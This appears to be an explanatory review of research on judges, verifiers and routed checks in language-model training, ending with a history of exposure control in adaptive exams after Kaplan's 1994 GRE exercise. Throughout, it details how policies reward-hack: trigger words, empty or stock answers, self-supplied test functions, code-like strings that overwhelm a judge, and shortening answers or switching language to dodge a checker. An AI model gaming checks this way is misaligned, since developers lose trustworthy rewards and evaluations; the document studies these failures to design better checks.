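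A nonsense answer never matches the reference, so it always reaches the judge. Huang and colleagues tested judges with fake answers such as a lone bracket, gibberish or a sentence asserting that the answer is correct. Their 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 23.6% of answers consisting only of an empty symbol. A mathematics-trained judge of the same size accepted 77.9% of answers that gave an explanation instead of a solution. A judge trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning accepted at most 1.1% of each of the six kinds of fake answer in their main comparison. Huang and colleagues suggest that fake answers have more opportunity to influence a judge that writes out its reasoning.

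*StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a physics benchmark, uses a judge to recheck rejected answers when ranking models, but uses only rules when the same verifier supplies training rewards, "to avoid reward hacking". Rechecking is useful in ranking because a false rejection lowers a model's score, and no policy is being trained to fool the judge.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) also uses strict rules for evaluation. Its verifier is an early-reject cascade that accepts an answer only if every stage succeeds, from extracting the answer to two symbolic comparisons. The verifier made no false accepts on 400 answers, and every disagreement with an 8-billion-parameter judge was over an answer that the judge accepted and the rules rejected. The paper keeps the strict version because the judge gave credit for unfinished work.

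### Measuring a blind spot with a hidden answer key

Outside mathematics, a matcher often has no answer key to use, so a judging model has to decide first. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies such a cascade. A small model, the student, answers every question, and a verifier reads the solution. If the verifier accepts it, the user receives it with no further check. If not, a larger model, the teacher, supplies a replacement. Under this early-accept design, users receive every wrong answer in the verifier's blind spot.

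Such a system can't measure how many wrong answers it accepts, so Rajput and colleagues used mathematics problems and hid the answer key from the verifier. The verifier read each problem and the student's full solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers used the key to identify which accepted answers were wrong. Except in control runs, the key never influenced which answers the system escalated or used for training. The researchers also kept the verifier's model, prompt and settings fixed, so any change in the results had to come from the students' answers.

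Rajput and colleagues first varied the student, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 300 GSM8K problems, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The blind-spot rate was 0.12 for the smallest student and 0.55 for the one with 14 billion parameters. The rates for the three largest students, from 7 billion parameters up, were too close to rank. The researchers conclude that stronger students make subtler mistakes, which a fixed verifier is more likely to accept.

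Gupta and Joshi cite supporting evidence from a separate study, in which the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers grew stronger.

### Could mistakes in the scoring explain the rise?

Part of the increase might come from how the experiment labeled answers wrong. On GSM8K, it checked final answers by exact match with the key, and matchers often reject correct answers. A stronger student gives more correct answers, so wrongly rejected ones make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong. The verifier rightly accepts most of these, but the experiment counted each acceptance as a failure.

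This effect can be large. Suppose the match fails 10% of correct answers, and the verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of truly wrong ones. The measured blind-spot rate is then 13% for a student that is right 30% of the time and 48% for one that is right 90% of the time, even though the true rate is 10% for both.

The error rates give some reason to suspect this. Even the larger students had roughly 70 of their 300 answers (23%) marked wrong, while Huang and colleagues measured a 12% error rate on GSM8K for the 7-billion-parameter base model from the same family. Different prompts or length limits could also explain the gap. Reading the accepted answers that were marked wrong against the key would show how much of the rise is real.

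### What a stronger verifier costs

Rajput and colleagues then kept the 7-billion-parameter student and varied the verifier, using 200 problems from the two hardest levels of MATH. The blind-spot rate was 0.42 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.09 with GPT-5-mini and 0.05 with GPT-4.1. Scoring mistakes are less of a concern here because the experiment compared answers symbolically instead of requiring an exact match. GPT-4.1 would also probably have accepted more of the answers marked wrong if many of them had been correct.

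GPT-4.1 sent 46% of answers to the teacher. The student was wrong on 39%, so even a perfect verifier would have escalated that many. By these figures, GPT-4.1 caught wrong answers amounting to 37% of the total and rejected correct answers amounting to 9%, about one correct answer in seven. Rajput and colleagues argue from the escalation rate that removing the blind spot this way loses the saving that justified the cascade, but most of the escalations were needed because the student was often wrong.

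The extra escalations also reduced the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted by the verifier, from about 16% with GPT-4o-mini (0.39 × 0.42) to about 2% with GPT-4.1.

### Why the system's own metrics missed the errors

The third experiment used the cascade to train the student. After each round, Rajput and colleagues fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers to the questions where the verifier had rejected the student's answer. They hoped the student would make fewer mistakes and escalations would fall. The student had 7 billion parameters, the verifier was GPT-4o-mini, and the problems came from GSM8K.

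The error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3% throughout according to the verifier, but ranged from 14% to 32% according to the answer key. The error rate of a student that received no training stayed near 13%.

The verifier's estimate was almost certain to be low. The delivered answers were those the verifier had already accepted, plus the teacher's replacements for the rest. Grading them again with the same verifier can reveal problems with the replacements, but not the wrong answers it has just passed. A falling escalation rate is just as ambiguous.

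The size of the gap is less certain because exact match may have overstated the true error rate here too, especially if fine-tuning changed how the student wrote its answers. Rajput and colleagues report that continued training eventually broke the student's output format. But the conclusion about the metrics doesn't depend on these percentages, because no calculation based only on the verifier's verdicts can count the errors the verifier misses.

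The training made the students worse every time Rajput and colleagues tried it, with students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and with teachers from the same model family and from another. They attribute this to training small models only on the hardest questions, with answers written in an unfamiliar style.

### The error that should remain if training works

Rajput and colleagues also worked out what should happen if the training did improve the student. Let q₀ be the student's initial error rate and β₀ the initial blind-spot rate. The wrong answers then fall into two groups:

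errors the verifier catches = q₀ × (1 − β₀)  
errors the verifier accepts = q₀ × β₀

Training corrects the errors the verifier catches, because only those lead to a teacher's answer, and the errors it accepts never enter the training data. If the teacher is always right and training on the caught errors doesn't also fix the accepted ones, the delivered error rate can't fall below q₀β₀. For the hard MATH problems, this predicts a floor of about 16% with GPT-4o-mini and 2% with GPT-4.1.

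Some improvement probably does carry over. If each error corrected in the first group removes γ errors from the second, the formula becomes

final error rate = q₀β₀ − γ × q₀ × (1 − β₀)

Since no real student improved, Rajput and colleagues tested the theory on a synthetic task in which the student, a simple statistical model, sorted inputs into ten classes. The verifier accepted any answer in a region covering 70% of the inputs and checked answers properly elsewhere. The student began with an error rate of 0.438, and the verifier accepted 76.4% of its errors, so q₀β₀ was 0.33. After eight rounds, the delivered error rate levelled off at 0.25, averaged over 20 random seeds. That implies a γ of about 0.83, so most of the improvement carried over.

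The simulation confirms that the proposed mechanism can work. But a floor above zero was nearly guaranteed, because the design kept the accepted errors out of the training data. How far the floor falls below q₀β₀ is specific to this task.

In a second version, the student also trained on its own accepted answers, including the wrong ones, and its error rate levelled off at 0.30 instead of 0.25. This version is closer to reinforcement learning with early accept, where a wrong answer that passes earns full reward. In the theoretical model, rewarding wrong answers this way can push the error rate above q₀β₀, although that didn't happen in the simulation. The predicted floor therefore shouldn't be read as an upper limit on the error rate of a policy trained on the verifier's verdicts.

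### Adding verifiers or random audits

Rajput and colleagues tested two remedies in the same simulation. One was to run four verifiers and accept an answer only if all four accepted it. This lowered the initial blind-spot rate from 0.76 to 0.40 and the floor from 0.25 to 0.14, but it required four verifier calls per answer. It works because, as with early reject, a wrong answer has to get past every verifier. The simulation gave each verifier an independent blind region, so the improvement would be smaller for real verifiers that share errors.

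The other remedy was to audit answers at random and add the corrected cases to the training data. Auditing 40% of the items lowered the floor only to 0.22. Rajput and colleagues attribute this to most audits landing where the verifier could already detect errors, but that explanation fits poorly with a blind region that covered 70% of the inputs.

The student's limited ability may be a better explanation. In a control run, the student trained on the correct label for every item and still got 24.8% of items wrong. If the verifier still accepted about three-quarters of those errors, the delivered error rate would be about 0.19. By this estimate, auditing 40% of items achieved half of what auditing every item could have achieved through training data alone. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well audits would work for a student that can learn more from them, or of how well they would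 work if they also corrected the verdict on each audited answer.

### How far the measurements reach

The real-model experiments covered only mathematics, with Qwen2.5 students and verifiers no newer than GPT-5-mini, all well behind the models of late 2026. Each training run used a single random seed, so another run might have gone differently. The comparisons of students and verifiers avoid this problem because they involved no training, but each blind-spot rate is based on roughly 70 to 170 wrong answers.

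Because the fine-tuning never improved a student, nobody has yet observed the q₀β₀ floor in a real language model. The synthetic verifier's blind region was also fixed, but a policy in training can change which kinds of wrong answer it writes.

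## What happens when a model is trained on rewards from routed checks?

Under early accept, an exploit that passes the cheap check earns the full reward in two cases: when the router never sends it to the strong check, and when the strong check passes it as well. Let x stand for the features of an answer that the router uses, such as its length. Let r(x) be the probability that the router sends an exploit with those features to the strong check, and f the probability that the strong check passes it. Then

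expected reward = 1 − r(x) + r(x) × f

Suppose the strong check passes only 2% of these exploits. An exploit that is routed to the strong check half the time receives an average reward of 0.51, and one that is routed there 5% of the time receives 0.95, even though the strong check's pass rate is the same in both cases.

Training can raise this reward by making the exploit better at fooling the strong check, which increases f, or by changing x so that r(x) falls. Lowering r(x) by 10 percentage points adds 0.098 to the reward, whatever its starting value. Raising f by 10 points adds 0.05 if r(x) is 0.5, but only 0.005 if r(x) is 0.05. When a router rarely escalates, the policy gains little from fooling the strong check because it can avoid that check.

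The exploit also competes with honest attempts. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability s and earns nothing when it fails, the exploit pays more whenever

r(x) < (1 − s) ÷ (1 − f)

On a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, the exploit earns more reward than honest work only if fewer than about 10% of exploit answers reach the strong check. On a problem that the policy solves 30% of the time, the limit is 71%. Hard problems therefore need much more escalation than easy ones for honest work to earn more reward.

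### How exploits drift towards weak scrutiny

Training can shift a policy toward answers that the router rarely sends to the strong check, even if the policy has no information about the router. Suppose the policy sometimes writes lookup tables, 10% of them short and 90% long, and the router sends 5% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones to the strong check. In a simplified version of training, each update multiplies the probability of an answer by e^(0.1 × its expected reward) and then rescales. The expected reward is 0.44 higher for short tables than for long ones, so after 100 updates short tables make up 90% of all lookup tables. The share of lookup tables sent to the strong check falls from about 46% to 9%, even though the router is unchanged.

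How much the policy can change x depends on which features the router uses. Some of the features that Hu and colleagues gave their routers came from the prompt, which a policy can read but not change. It could still learn to cheat selectively on the kinds of question that rarely get the strong check. A policy has more control over features of its answer. The simple rule that Dip and colleagues tested used an attempt's length and whether it had finished, and Kiyani and colleagues' system relies on a score from a weak check. A policy in training can shorten its answers, copy a format or stop expressing doubt, and any of these might lower r(x).

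### Which false accepts a policy learns to exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added known errors to a check and used it to train models. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, so an exact check could measure their true accuracy. The table shows how often two models answered correctly on a single attempt after training with different checks.

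| Check used in training | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also passes half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Also passes answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Also passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

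A check that passed half of all wrong answers at random did little damage, while one that passed wrong answers containing a particular trigger word left the models worse than before training. The two trigger words, "Certainly" and "python", had different effects because different behaviour came with them. Models trained with "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic, while those trained with "python" wrote code that nobody ran and then made up its output.

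To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that the exact check gives to answers containing it. They trained OLMo3 on 51 three-word triggers. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage caused accuracy to collapse, while common triggers with a positive one made accuracy level off too low. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage faded from the model's answers. The starting model also matters because it affects how common a trigger is. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error tied to that word did it no harm.

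The experiment also included triggers that worked only some of the time, which is similar to how an exploit works under a router. If a trigger works with probability p, a wrong answer receives an average reward of p, the same as an exploit with r = 1 − p that never fools the strong check. When the "python" trigger worked 80% of the time, training slowed badly but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen run began to recover after about 100 steps. When it worked half the time, the models didn't exploit it. By this comparison, an exploit with an average reward of 0.51 might disappear during training. An exploit with an average reward of 0.95 falls between the 80% and 100% cases, where the experiment has no data.

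It isn't clear why the half-time trigger failed. Gupta and Joshi attribute it to a low conditional advantage, but that figure comes from the exact check and doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. At the start, the models solved only about a fifth of the problems, so an exploit that worked half the time would have earned rewards more often. Perhaps they learned the arithmetic before they had written "python" often enough for training to reinforce it. If so, the same exploit could survive on a task that takes longer to learn.

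A router might use answer length to decide which answers to escalate. In runs where the check wrongly passed any answer whose length fell within a set range, the models usually exploited the error only partly, with a false-accept rate below 30%. The rate rose to around 50% for wider ranges, and exploitation was also worse when the range was close to the length that answers already had. A router that escalates only answers above some length leaves a very wide range of shorter answers unescalated, so length is probably easier to exploit there than in most of these runs.

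In the second experiment, the check rejected every answer written in English, even correct ones. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3 kept inserting repetitive English words that confused the language detector. This wasn't reward hacking, because the answers still had to be correct to earn a reward. But it shows that training can change how an answer is written to avoid an unfavourable rule.

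### Random errors, and how a router makes them exploitable

Other research also finds that models tolerate random errors well. Gupta and Joshi explain why with a short calculation. If errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, then

average reward of a wrong answer = false-accept rate  
average reward of a correct answer = 1 − false-reject rate

Comparing answers within a group removes whatever reward they have in common, so only the difference matters:

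J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate

As long as J is positive, training moves the model in the right direction, but more slowly. One study reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves a J of 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained on correct rewards. However, a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed, so J alone doesn't determine whether training succeeds.

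A router can turn such random errors into exploitable ones. Take the two checks from the comparison of early accept and early reject. The cheap one passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the strong one passes 95% and 2%. Suppose both err at random, and a router gives short answers only the cheap check and long answers only the strong one. If the policy's answers are correct with probability s at either length, then

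average reward for short answers = 0.20 + 0.70s  
average reward for long answers = 0.02 + 0.93s

Short answers earn more reward whenever s is below 78%. A policy that solves half its problems would therefore drift towards short answers, even if length were unrelated to quality. The router created this trigger by making leniency depend on length; neither check contains one by itself.

Checks can also weaken as the policy changes. The earlier finding that a verifier caught fewer wrong answers from stronger models came from outside reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show what happens within a run. Gupta and Joshi cite one measurement from training, in which the share of newly credited criteria that a weak medical judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

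### When a check ranks answers wrongly

The exact check in Egashira and colleagues' experiments covered only final answers. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can also score the reasons exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, giving 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out which features decided the outcome. The true score is high when the explanation cites all the deciding features and no others.

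Training on the true score raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on rules the model had not seen. A weaker check tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing every feature satisfies that check, and the model trained on it learned to do so. In two runs, the average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. In the first run, the final score on the weaker check was 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667.

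Some inaccurate checks did little harm. One used outdated rules with a rule missing, and the models trained on it still reached 0.875 and 0.840. It often gave the wrong score but nearly always ranked the better explanation higher, and group-relative training depends mostly on that ranking. Arunkumar and colleagues define a check's selection error as the chance that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher. Anyone can measure this before training. It was 4% for the outdated rules and 21% for the check that the model learned to satisfy by citing everything.

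Random errors did about as much harm as hacking in this experiment. When the check had a 15% chance of misreading whether each feature was cited, which affected about 80% of explanations, the true score ended at 0.678 and 0.648. The two problems looked different in the training logs, where the noisy check's own scores ended at 0.515 and 0.346, while the hacked check's ended close to 1.

In ten more training runs on a second implementation, the hacked check lowered the true score every time, but by 0.017 to 0.096 instead of the original 0.218. None of the explanations that Arunkumar and colleagues tested accounted for the difference.

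The result about ranking suggests a problem specific to routers, which can send explanations in the same group to different checks. Suppose a check scores every explanation 0.2 too low, and two explanations in a group deserve 0.8 and 0.7. If both get this check, they score 0.6 and 0.5, and their order stays the same. If the router sends the better explanation to this check and the other to an accurate check, they score 0.6 and 0.7, and training reinforces the worse explanation. Measuring each check's selection error separately would not reveal this problem. Designers can avoid it by using the same check for every explanation in a group.

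### Exploits that work on every prompt

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether it matters how many prompts have the same wrong answer accepted by the check. They trained a very small model, with 101,706 parameters, to multiply single digits. With only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the check accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in others many or all of the problems shared one. The number of false accepts was the same in every run.

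The effect comes from using the same weights for every problem. Suppose the check passes "17" on some problems and rejects it on others. Each pass makes the model more likely to write "17" on every problem, and each rejection makes it less likely to. Training therefore discourages an exploit that works on only one problem, because the check rejects it on the others, and reinforces an exploit that works on all of them.

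Before training, the wrong answer made up about 13% of the model's rewarded probability on an average problem. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and the model's true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all the problems shared the same wrong answer, its share averaged 16.0% and accuracy was 84.0%. The ten runs behind the 16.0% average ranged from 2% to 56%, and half ended below the starting level. With GRPO, the increase was much larger, at 66 percentage points. Giving each problem its own copy of the model removed the effect.

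The study also compared two repairs to a check that had both kinds of error. One removed the wrong answer shared by all the problems, and the other removed the separate wrong answers. Both fixed the same number of mistakes. At one learning rate, accuracy was 98.7% after repairing the shared error and 90.9% after repairing the separate ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 ± 9 points. The reward stayed above 97% after either repair, so a developer could not have told from the training logs which was better.

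A gap in one problem's tests is like a wrong answer specific to that problem. A routing rule applies to every problem, so it is more like a wrong answer shared across problems. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that the difference between separate and shared wrong answers may explain why studies of reward hacking disagree, though they haven't tested this on a large model. Consistent with this idea, Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which a policy trained for 800 steps on programming problems with leaky tests did not produce more of the wrong programs those tests passed.

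### How easily training finds an exploit

Researchers planted some of the errors described so far, but policies also find errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a judging model that approved answers beginning with stock phrases. After a policy was trained against it, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In a third study, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps.

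A designer can look for such errors before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) generates wrong answers of known types, runs them through a check and a stricter version of it, and records the answers that only the original check accepts. The checks had deliberate but realistic bugs, such as accepting the first number in a mathematics answer. The check with that bug accepted 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly eliminated the rest.

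Ray also let a simple learning algorithm choose among fixed answer templates, using the flawed mathematics check as its reward. The reward reached 0.97 while only 17% of the chosen answers were correct. In a separate test, a search found an exploit in the check for tool calls within two attempts in 98 of 100 trials. That result is less alarming given how common exploits were. About 87% of the wrong tool calls that Ray generated passed the flawed check, and if the search drew from a similar pool, two random picks would include an exploit 98% of the time. The experiments did not train a language model. A language model would have to produce an exploit itself before it could learn from it.

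The same method could test a router. Before training, the designer would take wrong answers that pass the lighter check, vary their length, format and tone, and record which versions the router fails to escalate. This would estimate r(x) for the features a policy can change.

### When the policy fools the stronger check

Some exploits work by increasing f. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports one from experiments that used its verifier, which included a judging model, as a reward. On search tasks, which normally require only one write action, the agent learned to fill that action with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. These strings overwhelmed the judge, which then passed failed attempts. The developers added a check on output style and saw no further hacking of this kind.

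In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) describe a longer chain of exploits. Their policy searched medical texts to answer questions, and a checker tested whether the evidence supported each claim. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130, because an answer with fewer claims gave the checker fewer to contradict. A penalty for very short answers brought the average back up to 216, but the policy then stopped searching on 98% of questions. A small bonus for searching fixed this. Later the policy switched to Chinese, which the checker's English prompt handled badly, and the researchers corrected this by instructing the policy to answer in English.

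A smaller local checker caused none of these problems, and the policy trained with it scored slightly higher on similarity to doctors' answers (0.600 versus 0.591). Ji and colleagues present this as a case where a moderate checker trains a better model than a strong one, but they ran each configuration only once and concede that the difference is within the noise. A third checker marked over 97% of claims as neutral, which gave the policy almost nothing to learn from, yet that policy scored 0.599. The similarity scores are therefore weak evidence of which checker was best. The more convincing finding is that the stronger checker brought no clear improvement and opened several new exploits.

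A larger experiment also supports using cheap checks. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, varying which judging model graded the answers against a list of criteria. Three leading models then graded the trained policies. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, scored on average 1 percentage point below those trained with the best judge in each setting. Grading medical answers cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks with Gemma, compared with $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6.

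The choice of cheap judge mattered, however. An even cheaper selection rule lost 6.2 points on one set of medical questions. Training with one weak judge left the smallest policy well below its starting score, and an 8-billion-parameter policy that graded itself also ended up worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well its policies had done, so a designer without those results might choose a worse judge. They also never trained a policy with the most expensive judges. The final grades would not reveal whether the policies had learned to exploit a weakness that all the judges share.

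These results still matter for routing. If one inexpensive check trains a policy almost as well as any other, running it on every answer saves nearly all the money. Because every answer gets the same check, the policy also can't gain by avoiding a stronger one.

### Training with a strong check on some answers

Egashira and colleagues rationed the exact check in the simplest way, by running it on only some training steps. With errors such as the "Certainly" trigger, running it on one step in ten restored most of the lost accuracy, though the models still learned the trigger. Once every answer contained the trigger, the flawed check passed them all. A group with identical rewards gives no training signal, so only the steps with the exact check still shaped the policy. With the "python" trigger, preventing a collapse required the exact check on every second step.

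*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a setup closer to a router. The researchers trained language models with GRPO and applied a strong check to only a selected share of the answers that passed a weak one. The rest kept their full reward, as under early accept. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each problem. The weak check had a flaw that let a program supply its own test function, which the check then ran instead of the real tests. About a quarter of the programs were already hacks when training started. To measure the true hacking rate, the researchers ran the strong check on every program but withheld most of the results from training.

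They compared several ways of choosing which third of the passing programs to check. One started with the problems where the fewest programs had passed, because GRPO gives a passing answer a larger advantage when fewer others in its group pass. A hack that is the only pass among 16 programs gets an advantage of 3.75, while a hack that is one of 12 passes gets 0.56, so catching the lone hack prevents much more harm.

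| Which passing programs got the strong check | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| A third, chosen individually at random | 46–56% |
| A third, in whole groups chosen at random | 36–52% |
| A third, from groups with the fewest passes first | close to 0% |

The ranges cover three runs of each rule. Random selection failed even though a caught hack earned −2.5, well below the 0.5 for an ordinary failure. A pass earned 3.5, so a hack with a one-in-three chance of being caught still averaged about 1.5. The targeted rule also ran only about half as many strong checks as either random rule, because it suppressed the hacks and so left fewer passing programs to check. (Moya and colleagues derive a general condition for when partial checking outweighs the pressure to hack.)

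The targeted rule worked only with the penalty. When a caught hack earned the same as an ordinary failure, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes left 46% of programs as hacks, no better than checking eight random groups. As hacking spread, more programs passed on every problem. The share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, and the rule gave those groups the lowest priority for the strong check. The policy as a whole moved to where r(x) was low by hacking more, without having to disguise any individual program.

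True accuracy on new programming problems hardly differed between the targeted and random groups, so the hacks seem mostly to have replaced failed attempts. In a second environment of arithmetic puzzles, models trained with the targeted rule solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new problems than with the random rule, though that comparison used only one run of the random rule. The targeted rule also needed a large enough budget. When only a tenth of the passing programs got a strong check, 40% to 45% were still hacks at the end of training.

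These runs lasted 40 steps, and the strong check was reliable. The selection rule also used only pass counts, not the programs' text, so the policy could not avoid the strong check by changing an answer's length or tone. Wu and Lu's router took the responses as input, and the policy they trained with it became more accurate, but they didn't count how often the policy was rewarded for wrong answers.

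The medical system also had a router, which limited searching and checking for each question based on features such as the question's length and clinical terms, and allowed more if the checker found many contradictions. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the router cut searches per question from 0.94 to 0.31, and answer quality was 0.601, compared with 0.591 without it. The policy couldn't alter the questions, but short answers with few claims would give the checker fewer contradictions to find, making extra searching and checking less likely. The switch to Chinese also happened while these limits were in force, although the checker's prompt is probably a better explanation than the limits.

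Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, route whole groups of answers instead of single answers. Their system normally rewards mathematics answers with an answer matcher. If every answer in a group fails, the matcher gives the policy nothing to learn from, so a second model scores the individual steps of each solution. According to Gupta and Joshi, using such a model as the main reward led to hacking, and in one case accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%. They report that using it only for failed groups avoided the problem. This rule leaves the policy little room to exploit the step scorer, because fooling it helps only when no answer in the group is correct. The whole group also gets the same check, so changing one answer's length or style can't get it an easier check than the others.

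## What did computerised exams learn from test-takers who knew the questions?

Adaptive exams also face test-takers who learn how the selection rule behaves. Maximum-information selection keeps choosing the same few questions, so someone who knows them in advance can score high without the ability the exam is meant to measure. Exam designers have worked since the 1980s on limiting how often each question appears, and a public failure in 1994 showed why the limits matter. Their methods offer some guidance for routers, although a router's main danger is running a check too rarely rather than too often.

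### How Kaplan rebuilt the GRE

In November 1993, Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced an adaptive version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an exam for applicants to American graduate schools. It was about half as long as the paper exam. The paper exam was given a few times a year with new questions each time, but people could take the adaptive one on almost any day, so ETS had to reuse questions. In May 1994, ETS assured a New York State Senate committee that it used many pools of questions at once. Federal judge Motz (1997) called this assurance ill-founded in the later lawsuit, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*. ETS had used a single pool since the launch and switched to a second one only in October 1994.

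Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent 22 employees to take the exam in the second half of 1994. Four went in August, when the first pool was still in use, and three went in October and November. Those three remembered many of the same questions, so Kaplan sent another 15 in different parts of the country. It compiled about 200 questions from their recollections and gave them to ETS in December. Kaplan estimated that its employees had recovered 70% to 80% of the questions, according to the *Los Angeles Times* in *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). If both figures are right, the pool held fewer than 300 questions, and 18 people were enough to recover most of it.

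ETS suspended the computerised exam until 3 January, though the *Deseret News* reported in *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994) that ETS had no evidence that any student had cheated this way. About 100,000 of that year's 420,000 test-takers used the computerised version. For most of 1995, ETS offered it on fewer days. It also rotated several question pools and wrote new ones faster.

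Kaplan and ETS disagreed about what the exercise had shown. Kaplan's GRE director told the *Los Angeles Times* he wanted to see what a few people could put together by talking to their friends. ETS's president, Nancy Cole, replied that coaching companies had a financial reason to want computerised exams gone, because year-round testing made their courses less profitable. ETS sued within weeks, alleging copyright infringement, breach of contract, fraud and unauthorised access to stored data.

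Motz accepted that Kaplan had proved the security problem, but noted that doing so had taken a large, organised effort and that some of Kaplan's statements to the press appeared to be untrue. He dismissed every claim except copyright, which he left for trial. He thought the evidence could support either the view that Kaplan had publicised a real flaw or the view that it had exaggerated the flaw to delay an exam it wasn't ready to teach.

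Kaplan settled the case before trial in January 1998, paying $150,000 and promising not to memorise ETS questions again (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*). It conceded that some of its actions had been inappropriate, but not that they were illegal. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*, Kaplan says it never had evidence of a student cheating on the computerised exam, and its lawyer says internal documents showed that ETS knew of the flaw before the launch.

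FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating* quotes from those documents. FairTest advocates for testing reform and has long criticised ETS, so its choice of quotations is not neutral. One ETS test designer had warned that no amount of exposure control could stop an organised group from memorising and sharing questions. Cole said in her deposition that, in November 1994, "one or two good memorizers" could have given a later test-taker a substantial advantage.

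Large-scale sharing did happen later. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) describes test-takers in China, South Korea and Taiwan who posted memorised questions online. An unknown number of students there raised their verbal scores dramatically in one academic year.

### What an exposure rate measures

A question's exposure rate is the share of test-takers who get it. In an exam of fixed length, the rates can't all be low. If everyone answers 25 questions from a pool of 500, the rates add up to 25, so their average is

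25 ÷ 500 = 5%

Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999) prove in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate* that no selection rule can change this average. Lowering the rate for one question therefore raises it for others, and the rates cannot all be kept below 5%.

What a rule can change is how evenly the exposure is spread, which determines how much two people's exams overlap. If a question has an exposure rate of r, two test-takers both get it with probability r². With many test-takers, this gives

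average overlap = sum of r² over the pool ÷ questions per exam

If all 500 questions have a rate of 5%, the average overlap is 5%. If 125 questions have a rate of 20% and the other 375 never appear, the average rate is still 5%, but the overlap is 20%.

Chen and colleagues simulated 20-question exams drawn from a pool of 360 mathematics questions. Without exposure control, two exams shared about 30% of their questions. With a 20% cap on exposure and rules to balance the topics, the overlap fell below 10%. In other simulations, with 30-question exams and no exposure control, doubling the pool to 720 questions lowered the overlap only from 37% to 34%. Wainer (2000) likewise argues in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law* that a larger pool alone can't solve the security problem.

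Overlap measures how much one earlier test-taker can pass on, but a group can pass on far more. Suppose 18 people each remember every question they get, and their exams are independent draws from the pool. If every question has a 5% exposure rate, the chance that at least one of them gets a particular question is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%. If the exam uses only 125 questions, each with a 20% exposure rate, the chance is 98%. Someone who studies the group's list would know 60% of the questions in the first exam and nearly all of them in the second, although both exams meet a 20% cap on exposure.

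*Case Studies in Computer Adaptive Test Design Through Simulation* (Eignor, Steffen and colleagues, 1993) describes the simulations behind the adaptive GRE, which already limited exposure with an extension of the Sympson–Hetter method. A limit on the share of test-takers who get a question doesn't limit the number who get it over several months, which helps to explain how the GRE could have exposure control and still be vulnerable.

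### The Sympson–Hetter method

Sympson and Hetter proposed their method in 1985. It separates two events: the selection rule picks a question as the best one available, and the exam actually administers it. Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, give the relation between them, which amounts to

exposure rate = selection rate × probability of administering the question once selected

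The designer can set the last term for each question, and finds the right values by simulation:

1. Choose a cap on exposure, say 20%.
2. Simulate many exams for test-takers with a typical range of abilities, and record how often the rule selects each question.
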